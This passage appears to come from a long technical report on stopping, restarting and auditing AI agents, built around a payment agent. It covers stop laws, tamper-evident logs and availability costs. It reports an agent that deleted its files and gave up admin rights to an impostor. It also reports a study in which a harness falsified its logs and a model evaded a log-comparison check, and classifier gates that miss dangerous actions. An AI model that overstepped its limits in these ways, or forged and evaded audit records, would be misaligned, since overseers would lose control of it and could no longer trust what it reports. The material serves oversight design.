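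This test shows that the software sent every halt down one of the two permitted paths, but not whether people would decide well or how long they would take. The preprint's proof that every halt ends in a recovery or a signed decision assumes that someone signs. Another proof limits the time needed to assemble the evidence, but not the time the person takes to respond.

A time limit on evidence could encourage hasty decisions. In the tests, the verifier rejected a decision if its evidence was more than five minutes old, so a finance manager who spent ten minutes investigating a halt would need new evidence before signing. The limit helps prevent the reuse of old approvals, but a separate check does this more precisely by accepting each approval only once. In the preprint's test with that check switched off, the verifier accepted the same approval 1,000 times.

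The window's length also needs care. In tests designed to push six open models into increasingly risky behaviour, five crossed the drift threshold after an average of 151 to 264 steps, and the sixth did not cross it within 500. The preprint recommends a window of at least three standard deviations of the number of steps a model takes to cross the threshold, and at most half the average. Google's Gemma model took an average of 264 steps, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so its window could be about 16 to 132 steps long. According to the preprint, the upper limit is there so that the system declares the halt before drift reaches the threshold. But the preprint also defines the window as opening only after drift reaches the threshold, so the system would classify Gemma's halt as persistent somewhere between steps 280 and 396.

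Drift is a poor measure of a single mistake. One fraudulent payment among 10,000 would barely change the agent's average behaviour, and the money would be gone long before the measurement window ended. The payment company would still need to check every order and latch the session shut when an account number does not match.

### Who may stop and who may restart

Perez approaches the same problem through law and asks who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The article compares four *paradigms of interruption*, each based on a familiar technology.

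| Paradigm | Who may stop it | Whose knowledge counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: an escalator | Anyone present | Anyone who sees the danger | People may fail to press the button, or press it needlessly |
| Sequenced: a process plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Certified experts and officials | An abrupt stop can cause an accident |
| Networked: a railway | Passengers can raise an alarm, while drivers and controllers also trigger and check stops | Passengers and professionals | Stopping one train affects others |
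| Distributed: an AI agent | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Several parties, each with part of the picture | Stopping one part leaves others running |

Letting anyone stop a machine does not ensure that someone will. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than 20 minutes riders walked past him without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and cause falls.

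Shutting down a process plant takes expertise, but the person who first notices a danger may not have the authority to act. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

These examples suggest that the payment company should let more people stop the agent than restart it. A needless stop usually delays some invoices, whereas a mistaken restart can lose money for good. A warehouse employee who recognizes a false invoice could be allowed to latch the session handling it, while only two or three people in finance could reset it. Perez points out that whoever profits from continued operation may have little incentive to interrupt it. Nobody whose bonus depends on how many invoices the agent pays should therefore be able to reset the session.

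Stop commands also need protection against impostors. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company can reduce this danger by making a stop easy to trigger but harmless if triggered by mistake. The stop should hold proposals and preserve the session, without deleting anything or transferring rights.

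### Legal duties to be able to stop

Laws on AI cover how to stop a system in far more detail than how to restart it. Perez examined 40 instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specifies when operation may resume. The 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting these as one entry would make the proportion seven out of 28, which is higher but still low.

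The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Most apply to a service, its use or its availability on the market. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running AI system. Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete in any national law. Under the Vietnamese law, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require its suspension, recall or reassessment.

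Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment but probably not those that pay supplier invoices. Once the rule applies, providers will have to build high-risk systems so that human overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. An explanatory passage in the Act adds that such systems should have operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which supports placing the latch outside the AI system.

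The Act does not define a safe state or specify what evidence justifies pressing the button. No public authority may press it. Article 26(5) requires a company that uses a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped, and the Act does not set the conditions for using it again.

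A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give a public authority more direct power. It would initially cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after determining that a serious incident had occurred, such as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that caused ten deaths. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no direct access to its servers.

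In effect, the bill would create a latched shutdown, but it has no rule on when an order expires or what the company must show before restarting the system. The company would have to preserve the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so an order would not destroy the system. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

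Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Lieu called in August for Congress to pass it before the end of the year. According to Perez, it had not become law by 4 October and was before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government probably could not use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. This objection applies mainly to the government's emergency orders, since the company could use the required stop controls without waiting for an order. Thierer also warns that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety.

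Two California bills that never became law would also have required stops. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of large models to be able to shut down training, the model and every derivative under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act of 2026, which dealt with companion chatbots, had a clearer rule for resumption. If a user expressed a credible crisis a second time within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the message in context and decided what to do.

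## Keeping a decision record that outsiders can verify

The finance employee uses the gate's record to decide whether to reset the session behind the €31,800 payment. An insurer or auditor may need the same record a year later and, unlike the employee, may suspect that the company has altered it. The record must contain enough detail to judge the decision and be hard to falsify without an outsider noticing.

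### What one record contains

The record of the refused payment might look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | 48,213; 6 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Session and agent version | Session 83; payment agent 2.4 |
| Request | Invoice 5093, which finance assigned to this session |
| Proposed action | Pay €31,800 to the account ending 0417 |
| Rules | Root policy, version 3; operational policy, version 12 |
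| Data | Supplier register, version 881; registered account ends 7752 |
| Result of each check | Well formed: pass. Bound to request: pass. Permitted: pass. Within limits: pass. Account matches: fail |
| Verdict and reason | Deny; evidence unsatisfied |
| Effect | No order sent; session 83 latched |
| Writer | Payment gate |
| Protection | Hash of record 48,212; hash of this record |

The exact amount and account number matter most. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft standard for agent identity from the IETF, an internet standards body, include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. An entry reading "supplier payment, denied" would be useless here because the dispute is about the account.

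The version numbers matter because rules and data change. If the supplier really does move to a new bank next month, an investigator who compares the old proposal with the new register will wrongly conclude that the gate made a mistake.

The evidence should not include the agent's own explanation. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, each record holds structured inputs, version numbers, the decision and a reason code, but not the model's private reasoning. The agent's reasons for trusting the forged e-mail might help an investigator find the cause, but they cannot show that the payment was valid.

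The payment gate judges one proposal at a time, but a system that chooses among several ways to reach a goal has more to record. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026), a single-author preprint, defines a *decision artifact* with seven parts: the goal, the policy versions, the context, all the candidates, the chosen plan, the rejected alternatives with reasons, and the grounds for preferring the chosen plan. Chernov compared this artifact with the log of an admission controller, a checker that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a computing cluster. The comparison used six questions that an auditor might try to answer from the record alone.

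| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again? | Yes | No |

On average, 6.0 of the questions could be answered from the artifact and 2.0 from the log. But Chernov chose the questions, and three of the four that the log left unanswered concern a choice among alternatives, which an admission controller never makes. The prototype also got a perfect score without recording any context and while storing the goal only as an identifier, so a perfect score does not mean the record is complete, even by the preprint's own definition.

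The last question matters most for the payment gate. Chernov re-derived all ten decisions by picking the highest-ranked candidate that had passed the policy. This method relies on the recorded policy results being correct, so it would not detect a false "pass" in the record.

### Recording before acting

The gate has to store a verdict before it acts on it. If it sent the €12,400 order first and crashed before writing the record, the money would leave the account and no record would explain why. Databases avoid the same problem with *write-ahead logging*, which stores a description of each change before making it. For a payment, the order is:

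1. The gate stores the proposal, the verdict and a unique payment reference, and waits until the disk confirms the write.
2. It sends the order to the bank with that reference.
3. It stores the bank's answer.

The storage has to survive a crash, like the stable storage in Schneider's processor. If the gate crashes during the first step, it has sent nothing, and the agent can submit the proposal again. If it crashes later, it may leave a record with an "allow" verdict but no outcome. After restarting, the gate looks for such records and checks each reference with the bank. If the bank has accepted the order, the gate adds the missing outcome.

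If the bank has no record of the order, the order may still be on its way. The gate should then check that the verdict is still valid and resend the order under the same reference, so that the bank can reject a duplicate. If the bank does not recognize duplicates, someone has to wait for the account statement.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* uses a similar two-step procedure. Its gate first reserves permission for one exact action, then uses up the reservation when the action commits. If an identical request is retried, the gate returns the stored record of the first attempt, but it refuses a different request under the same identifier. The preprint's proofs assume that actions and changes to the gate's state happen in one indivisible order. When the action takes place at a bank across a network, there is always a gap between the action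 and the state change, so the enquiry after a crash is still necessary.

### A hash chain over three records

Even if a gate writes its records in the right order, an administrator can edit them later if they are kept in an ordinary database. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper by the group behind *Auditable Claims*, grades protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

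A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code. In a *hash chain*, each record's code depends on the record's contents and on the previous code. For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous code by 7, add the record's amount in hundreds of euros and keep the last two digits.

| Record | Amount | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12,400 | 0 × 7 + 124 = 124 | 24 |
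| 2 | €31,800 | 24 × 7 + 318 = 486 | 86 |
| 3 | €7,900 | 86 × 7 + 79 = 681 | 81 |

Suppose a manager wants to play down the attempted fraud and changes the second amount to €3,800. The calculation now gives 206, so the code should be 06, but the stored code is 86. If the manager changes the 86 to 06, the third record no longer fits, because 6 × 7 + 79 = 121 gives 21 instead of 81. If the manager also changes that code to 21, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who had already written down the original final code, 81, can tell that anything has changed.

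Another weakness of the toy function is that changing the amount to €1,800 also gives 86. Real systems hash every field, not just the amount, using functions such as SHA-256. It produces a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions from a separate machine, keeps such a chain. Its checking function recalculates the codes from the start and reports whether the first break is a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous code or an altered row. The paper acknowledges that someone with enough access can rewrite the entire table, as the manager did, and that only a copy of the latest code held elsewhere will reveal the change.

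### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

Checking one old record against the latest code of a chain requires recalculating every code in between. A *Merkle tree* makes this much faster. The company hashes each record, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one code remains, called the *root*. Changing any record changes the root.

With four records, an insurer can check that record 2 is in the tree if it has that record, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. It hashes record 2, hashes the result together with the hash of record 1, then hashes that together with the combined hash of records 3 and 4, and compares the final hash with the root it trusts. The hashes supplied with the record form an *inclusion proof*. Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a million records (about 2²⁰) need about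 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The payment company would reach a million records in 100 days, and the insurer could verify the refused payment without seeing any of the others.

The insurer still needs a root that the company cannot replace. The company can regularly send an outside party a signed *checkpoint* that contains the root, the number of records and the time. The company then cannot alter an earlier record without contradicting the checkpoint. A short proof can also show that each new tree contains the previous one unchanged. Records written since the last checkpoint are not yet protected from alteration. With hourly checkpoints and a steady flow of proposals, that would be up to about 417 records.

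*Mandato* (2026) describes a design that checks agents' actions against signed mandates and attaches trusted timestamps to the roots of batches of records. The plan is to use qualified timestamps and seals from accredited providers, which would give the timestamped roots a legal presumption of integrity under the EU's eIDAS regulation.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on public Merkle trees. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, and a browser trusts many authorities. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Google engineers then developed *Certificate Transparency*, and the IETF published its specification in 2013.

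Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. Major browsers reject certificates that lack these promises. Monitoring services read the logs and alert domain owners to certificates they did not request. In 2015, Google discovered from the logs that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

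The browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates matters as much as the tree. An authority could leave a certificate out of the logs, but then it would not work for most visitors. A bank could have the same effect on the payment company by rejecting any order that lacks a signed promise from an outside log.

A dishonest log operator could still show one tree to browsers and another to domain owners. Each tree would be internally consistent, so browsers and domain owners would have to compare roots to discover the difference. Unlike certificates, the payment company's invoices are not public, so it could not publish its records. It could instead give outsiders the roots and keep each record private until someone needs it.

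### Actions missing from the log

A log can pass verification even if records are missing. The manager could delete the second record, renumber the third and recalculate its code as 47 (24 × 7 + 79 = 247). If the company then signed the shortened log, both the chain and the signature would verify. An outside checkpoint taken after the second record would expose the deletion, but no checkpoint can reveal a record that the gate never wrote.

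*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that stores hash-chained agent records with checkpoints on a blockchain, and it explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That can be true for entries that have reached a checkpoint, but not for actions that nobody recorded.

In the preprint *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a hash chain proves when the program that writes the record is unreliable. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent's harness, and made the harness falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also had a language model audit the code of 16 agent frameworks, and the audit found none that keeps a record an outsider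 can check without trusting the framework. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts.

Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one other kind of rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete.

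Dai and colleagues propose a *second writer*, a separate process that logs everything the harness exchanges with the model, every program it starts and every file it changes. A comparison program checks this log against the harness's own and looks for entries that appear in only one of them. The harness omitted any entry that appears only in the second writer's log, and invented or altered any entry that appears only in its own.

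This comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with its rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented content raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An attacking model that knew the rules evaded detection by copying a genuine sentence to another place in the record. This worked in all 35 attempts until the researchers fixed the gap with a one-line change.

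In the hardest case, the harness also misled the model by changing the output of a failing software test to "passed" before the model saw it, so the log of their exchange contained the same false result. The second writer had also recorded the test program's exit code, which showed the failure and exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed. These results come from 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they do not show how well the method would work for long-running agents.

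The bank is a natural second writer for payments. If a payment on the bank statement has no decision record, it bypassed the gate, and a record of a sent order with no matching payment needs an explanation. The bank cannot confirm refusals because it never sees refused proposals. To check those, the company could compare its records with the model provider's copies of the agent's calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved such copies for 708 calls, and all of them matched the second writer's log exactly.

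### Claims that records can settle

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires a claim to specify four things before anyone examines the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our gate checks every payment" is too vague to audit. A company could instead claim that every supplier payment in September 2026 followed an "allow" verdict for the same amount and account under version 3 of its policy. The bank would supply the statement, and the gate's operator would supply the decision records.

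Such a claim can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. The paper illustrates this with a firm that claims a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. In an invented set of records, one e-mail went out after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, but the log of the separate server that issues formal approvals shows none for it. This contradicts the claim if the log is complete. For another e-mail, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost, so no one can tell whether an approval was issued, and the verdict is undecidable.

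An agent's log may have a valid signature and list three e-mails when the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, or a person may have used the same account. A record of which program sent each e-mail might show which happened, but more signatures would not.

The paper derives three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent:

- Evidence independent of the agent's operators must rule out unrecorded violations.
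- If the policy requires approval, independent evidence must show that a person approved the exact details, such as the recipient and attachment.
- The auditor must test completeness separately from integrity.

The proof of the first condition compares two possible months. In one, the agent sends two approved e-mails and records both. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and does not record it. The log is the same in both months, so any rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, because the signature would cover the same two entries in both months.

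The proof assumes that independent writers are accurate and that the agent's operators cannot alter those writers' records. If the same team runs the payment agent and the gate, the gate's log does not count as independent. The paper does not test how well auditors would apply the method in practice.

### Repeating the decision with a second program

Even a complete and unaltered record may contain a wrong decision. The records in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, called *receipts*, let another program repeat the gate's work without using the gate's decision code. The program starts from the approved task and the initial state, goes through the receipts in order, and recalculates the agent's plan, the permitted actions and each verdict.

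In the preprint's tests, the second program replayed 867 receipts and agreed with the gate on all 96 cases. It also rejected all 2,692 records that the researchers had altered. They had also recalculated the outer hashes in 1,631 of these, so the program had to find the error in the contents. If someone changed the verdict on the €31,800 payment to "allow" and recalculated the hashes, such a program would detect that the account numbers still differ.

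The checker would not detect the forgery if the forger also changed the registered account number in the record to match. An outsider could discover the change only by comparing the record with an independent copy of the supplier register. The same researchers wrote the gate and its checker, so a misunderstanding of the rules could affect both.

### When the log cannot be written

A gate that must store a verdict before acting on it can't send payments while its log is unavailable. The company still has to decide what else should stop, and general-purpose systems handle this in different ways.

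| System | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, "Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits" | Windows cannot write a security event, usually because the log is full and its settings forbid overwriting | The machine halts with a stop error |
| Linux kernel audit | The kernel cannot deliver an audit record, for example because too many are waiting | Depending on the setting, it does nothing, prints a warning or halts with a kernel panic |
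| Linux audit daemon, which writes the log to disk | The disk is nearly full, is full or has an error | Options include ignoring the problem, alerting someone, suspending logging, switching to single-user mode and halting |
| NIST SP 800-53, control AU-5 | A failure in audit logging | The organization alerts named staff within a set time and takes further actions that it has chosen |
| AU-5, enhancement 4 | Logging failures that the organization specifies | Full shutdown, partial shutdown or reduced operation, unless another way of logging exists |

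The Windows setting latches the shutdown, so after the halt only administrators can log on until one of them has saved and cleared the log and switched the setting back on. The setting is off by default, and Microsoft warns that an attacker could force a shutdown by flooding the log with events. The Linux daemon's standard configuration fails open, because when the disk is full it suspends logging and lets the machine keep running.

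NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls. All three of its baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, include AU-5, which covers responses to audit logging failures, but none includes the enhancement that shuts the system down when logging fails. Organizations therefore have to decide whether missing records are worse than a stopped service.

For the payment company, a partial shutdown makes more sense than halting the machine, because the gate still has to query the bank about orders already sent. A second log on separate storage could let the most urgent payments continue, and a warning when the first log is three-quarters full would prevent most of these shutdowns.

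### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A company that discovers fraud in its annual audit may need logs that are more than six months old.

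The Act lists minimum record contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* observes that for everything else, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

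Two unfinished standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical basis. European harmonised standards refer to it and map their requirements to the Act, so companies that follow these European standards can benefit from a presumption of conformity.

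ISO/IEC 24970 has been at stage 50.20, part of the final approval process, since 28 August 2026. An earlier catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition, though that may have changed. The draft of prEN 18229-1 went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its official status on 29 September was "Under Approval".

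### Privacy and storage

Keeping records for a long time conflicts with the duty to delete personal data, which can include a self-employed supplier's bank details. *Mandato* can store a hash of a sensitive value, such as an account number, instead of the value. The company can reveal the account number later, and anyone can check it against the hash. The hash's input should include a secret random number, or someone with a list of suppliers' account numbers could hash each one until one matched.

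*aiAuthZ* encrypts sensitive contents and erases them after the retention period. Its chain covers hashes of the contents instead of the encrypted data, so the chain can still be verified after erasure. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts contents by default and can disclose a single event without the rest. After erasure, an outsider could still verify that the gate refused a payment at 10:42, but not that the account numbers differed. The company should therefore keep the contents until the time for disputes has passed.

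Deleting entire records can also make it impossible to check whether the set is intact. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets operators either keep the Merkle roots and inclusion proofs of the deleted records or accept a date before which nobody can make this check.

Storage is a weaker objection for a system of this size. In the subgoal preprint, the median receipt was 847 bytes for authorizing an action and 1,673 bytes for committing it. At 10,000 payments a day, that is about 25 megabytes a day, or 9 gigabytes a year. Complete transcripts of the agent's work take more space, and a second writer's log adds to the total. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the second log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. Their version took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole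 file at every step and the second writer kept every copy.

### Logs that nobody reads

A company may keep perfect records and never read them, though reading them helps to explain failures. Dai and colleagues used three language models as examiners. The models identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the record, and in at most 17 per cent when they had only the final code.

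Both models and people are poor at noticing false records. One model flagged 49 per cent of altered records and 5 per cent of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of altered records, but 42 per cent of unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of altered records and 10 per cent of unaltered ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words.

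The payment company should therefore have a program do the routine comparison and send people only the exceptions. Each night, the program could match the bank statement against the decision records. The company could occasionally delete a record on purpose to test whether the program still flags the gap. If €31,800 left the account without a recorded verdict, someone in finance would find out the next morning, when there might still be time to ask the bank to recover it.

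## Calculating what strict shutdown costs in availability

A gate that stops the payment service prevents wrong payments, but it also delays the right ones. In his Tandem study, Gray separates the two aims. Reliability means not doing the wrong thing, whereas availability means doing the right thing within the required time. He calculates availability from how long a system runs between failures and how long each repair takes:

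availability = operating time / (operating time + repair time)

The payment gate's repair time is the total time from shutdown to restart, including the wait for someone with the authority to reset it.

### Six stops a day

Suppose the gate catches all five invalid proposals a day and wrongly refuses one valid proposal in 10,000. That makes about six stops for every 24 hours of operation. If each stop halts the whole service for 30 minutes, the service is down for three hours for every 24 it runs, and availability is 24/27, or 88.9 per cent. If each stop halts a single session for 30 minutes, the company loses three session-hours out of about 4,800, or 0.06 per cent.

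| False refusals of valid payments | Stops per 24 hours of operation | Availability if each stop halts the service | Session time lost if each stop halts one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 88.9% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 76.2% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 250 | 45 | 51.6% | 0.47% |
| 1 in 100 | 105 | 31.4% | 1.08% |

A better check can recover only part of this loss. Even with no false refusals, the five justified stops would reduce availability to 24/26.5, or 90.6 per cent, if each one halted the whole service. Halting one session at a time recovers far more availability than improving the check.

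Repairs also have to average 30 minutes when stops happen at night. If one of the six stops happens after the finance department has gone home and lasts 14 hours, total repair time rises to 16.5 hours and availability falls to 59.3 per cent.

Narrow stops save the service's time but not the staff's, because someone still has to investigate each one.

### Error rates of a gate in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a gate that checks a coding agent's riskier actions with a classifier. In a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's staff, the gate blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In a separate set of only 52 dangerous actions, it missed 17 per cent.

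The gate has two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and on its own it would block 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and miss 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The second rechecks the actions the first flags. It allows most of the harmless actions among them, but also some of the dangerous ones.

At a false-refusal rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 200 harmless actions has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false refusal (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). Anthropic therefore decided against ending the session after every refusal. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and escalates to a person.

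This keeps the agent working but gives it more attempts. If the gate has a 17 per cent chance of missing each dangerous proposal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of an agent's first three dangerous proposals gets through is about 43 per cent.

Interruptions also wear down the people who respond to them, an effect the availability formula does not include. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one request for a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, while the automatic gate blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. These are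 Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

### What stopped Tandem's computers

Gray examined seven months of failures that customers reported to Tandem from more than 2,000 systems. He excluded failures of new products with recurring faults and of disks without a duplicate, which left 107 failures.

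| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance, operation and configuration) | 42% |
| Software | 25% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Environment, such as power cuts | 14% |
| Unknown | 3% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. Gray also estimated that customers reported only about half of all failures, and mostly left out failures that they or their environment had caused. The true share for administration may therefore be higher.

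These machines were built to survive hardware faults, so their figures don't carry over directly to a payment agent. But they suggest that latching has a drawback, because every latched stop adds a manual step to recovery. Someone who does 15 resets a day has more chances to reset the wrong session than someone who does six.

Gray found that all but one of 132 software faults disappeared on a second attempt, which suggests that retrying could avoid some of those resets. The faults came from the program that manages print jobs, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. He also cites a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76 per cent of the faults they handled.

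If the supplier register fails to respond 20 times a day, on top of the six stops already counted, and each failure halts the whole service until a person resets it, availability falls to 24/37, or 65 per cent. An automatic retry that succeeds 76 per cent of the time would raise availability to about 82 per cent, and one that succeeds as often as Tandem's would raise it to almost 89 per cent.

Repair may also take longer than the reset. In Gray's timeline of a typical outage on a conventional large system, the operating system and database are running again after 17 minutes, but the terminal network isn't back until minute 70, and users don't resume work until minute 90. The load is heaviest just after the restart because work has piled up. During a 30-minute halt, the payment company would accumulate about 200 proposals, and the gate would have to check them all.

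### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping on weak evidence wastes working time, and waiting for strong evidence lets some invalid output through. The company can find the point where the two expected costs are equal. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is invalid, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the harm that a justified stop prevents. Stopping costs *C* if the proposal turns out to be valid, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Continuing has an expected cost of *pH*. The company should therefore stop when

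*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a needless stop costs €2,000 and a justified one prevents a loss of €50,000, stopping has the lower expected cost when the probability that the stop is justified exceeds 2,000/52,000, or about 3.8 per cent. At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected cost is €1,980 for stopping and €500 for continuing. At 10 per cent, it is €1,800 for stopping and €5,000 for continuing.

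The classifier described earlier falls almost exactly on this threshold. With four justified stops a day and about 100 needless ones, a flagged payment has a 3.8 per cent chance of being invalid. The needless stops would cost the company about €200,000 a day, and the justified ones would prevent losses of €200,000.

A narrower stop costs less, so its threshold is lower. If needlessly halting one session costs €50 in staff time, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the same classifier becomes well worth using. The company can therefore halt a session on weaker suspicion than it would need to halt the service.

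The formula makes several assumptions:

- The estimate of *p* is accurate, so that about 4 per cent of proposals rated at 4 per cent really are invalid.
- The stop certainly prevents the harm, and *H* already allows for whatever a justified stop costs. If every stop cost €2,000, justified or not, and *H* were still €50,000 before that cost, the threshold would be *C*/*H*, or 4 per cent.
- The company minds one loss of €50,000 exactly as much as 100 losses of €500.
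- One stop does not make another more likely, for example by showing a fraudster what works.

As *H* grows, the threshold approaches zero. If a single wrong action could cost €50 million, the company should stop at any probability of error above 0.004 per cent. But five in 10,000 proposals are invalid, so the average proposal has a 0.05 per cent probability of error before any check. Under the formula, the gate would stop on an average proposal even without a warning sign. The company should not let the agent take that kind of action unless the check can bring the probability of error below 0.004 per cent for the proposals it passes. Alternatively, the company can limit the harm by design. The €50,000 payment limit does this for each payment, though not for a series of them.

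When *H* is merely uncertain, a range may be enough. If the harm is between €10,000 and €1 million, the threshold is between 16.7 and 0.2 per cent. The company should stop above 16.7 per cent and continue below 0.2 per cent, wherever the harm falls in its range. Between those thresholds, it could hold the single payment for a person to review, which needs less evidence than a stop because it costs less.

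### Voting between checks

A company can also run several checks and decide how many must flag a payment before the gate stops it. Suppose each check misses 1 per cent of invalid payments and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of valid ones, and the checks' errors are independent.

If either of two checks can stop a payment, an invalid one gets through only when both miss it, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. But false alarms almost double, because either check can raise one. If both checks must object to stop a payment, misses almost double, and a false alarm stops a payment only when both checks raise one. With three checks and a majority vote, an error occurs only when two checks fail together, and there are three possible pairs.

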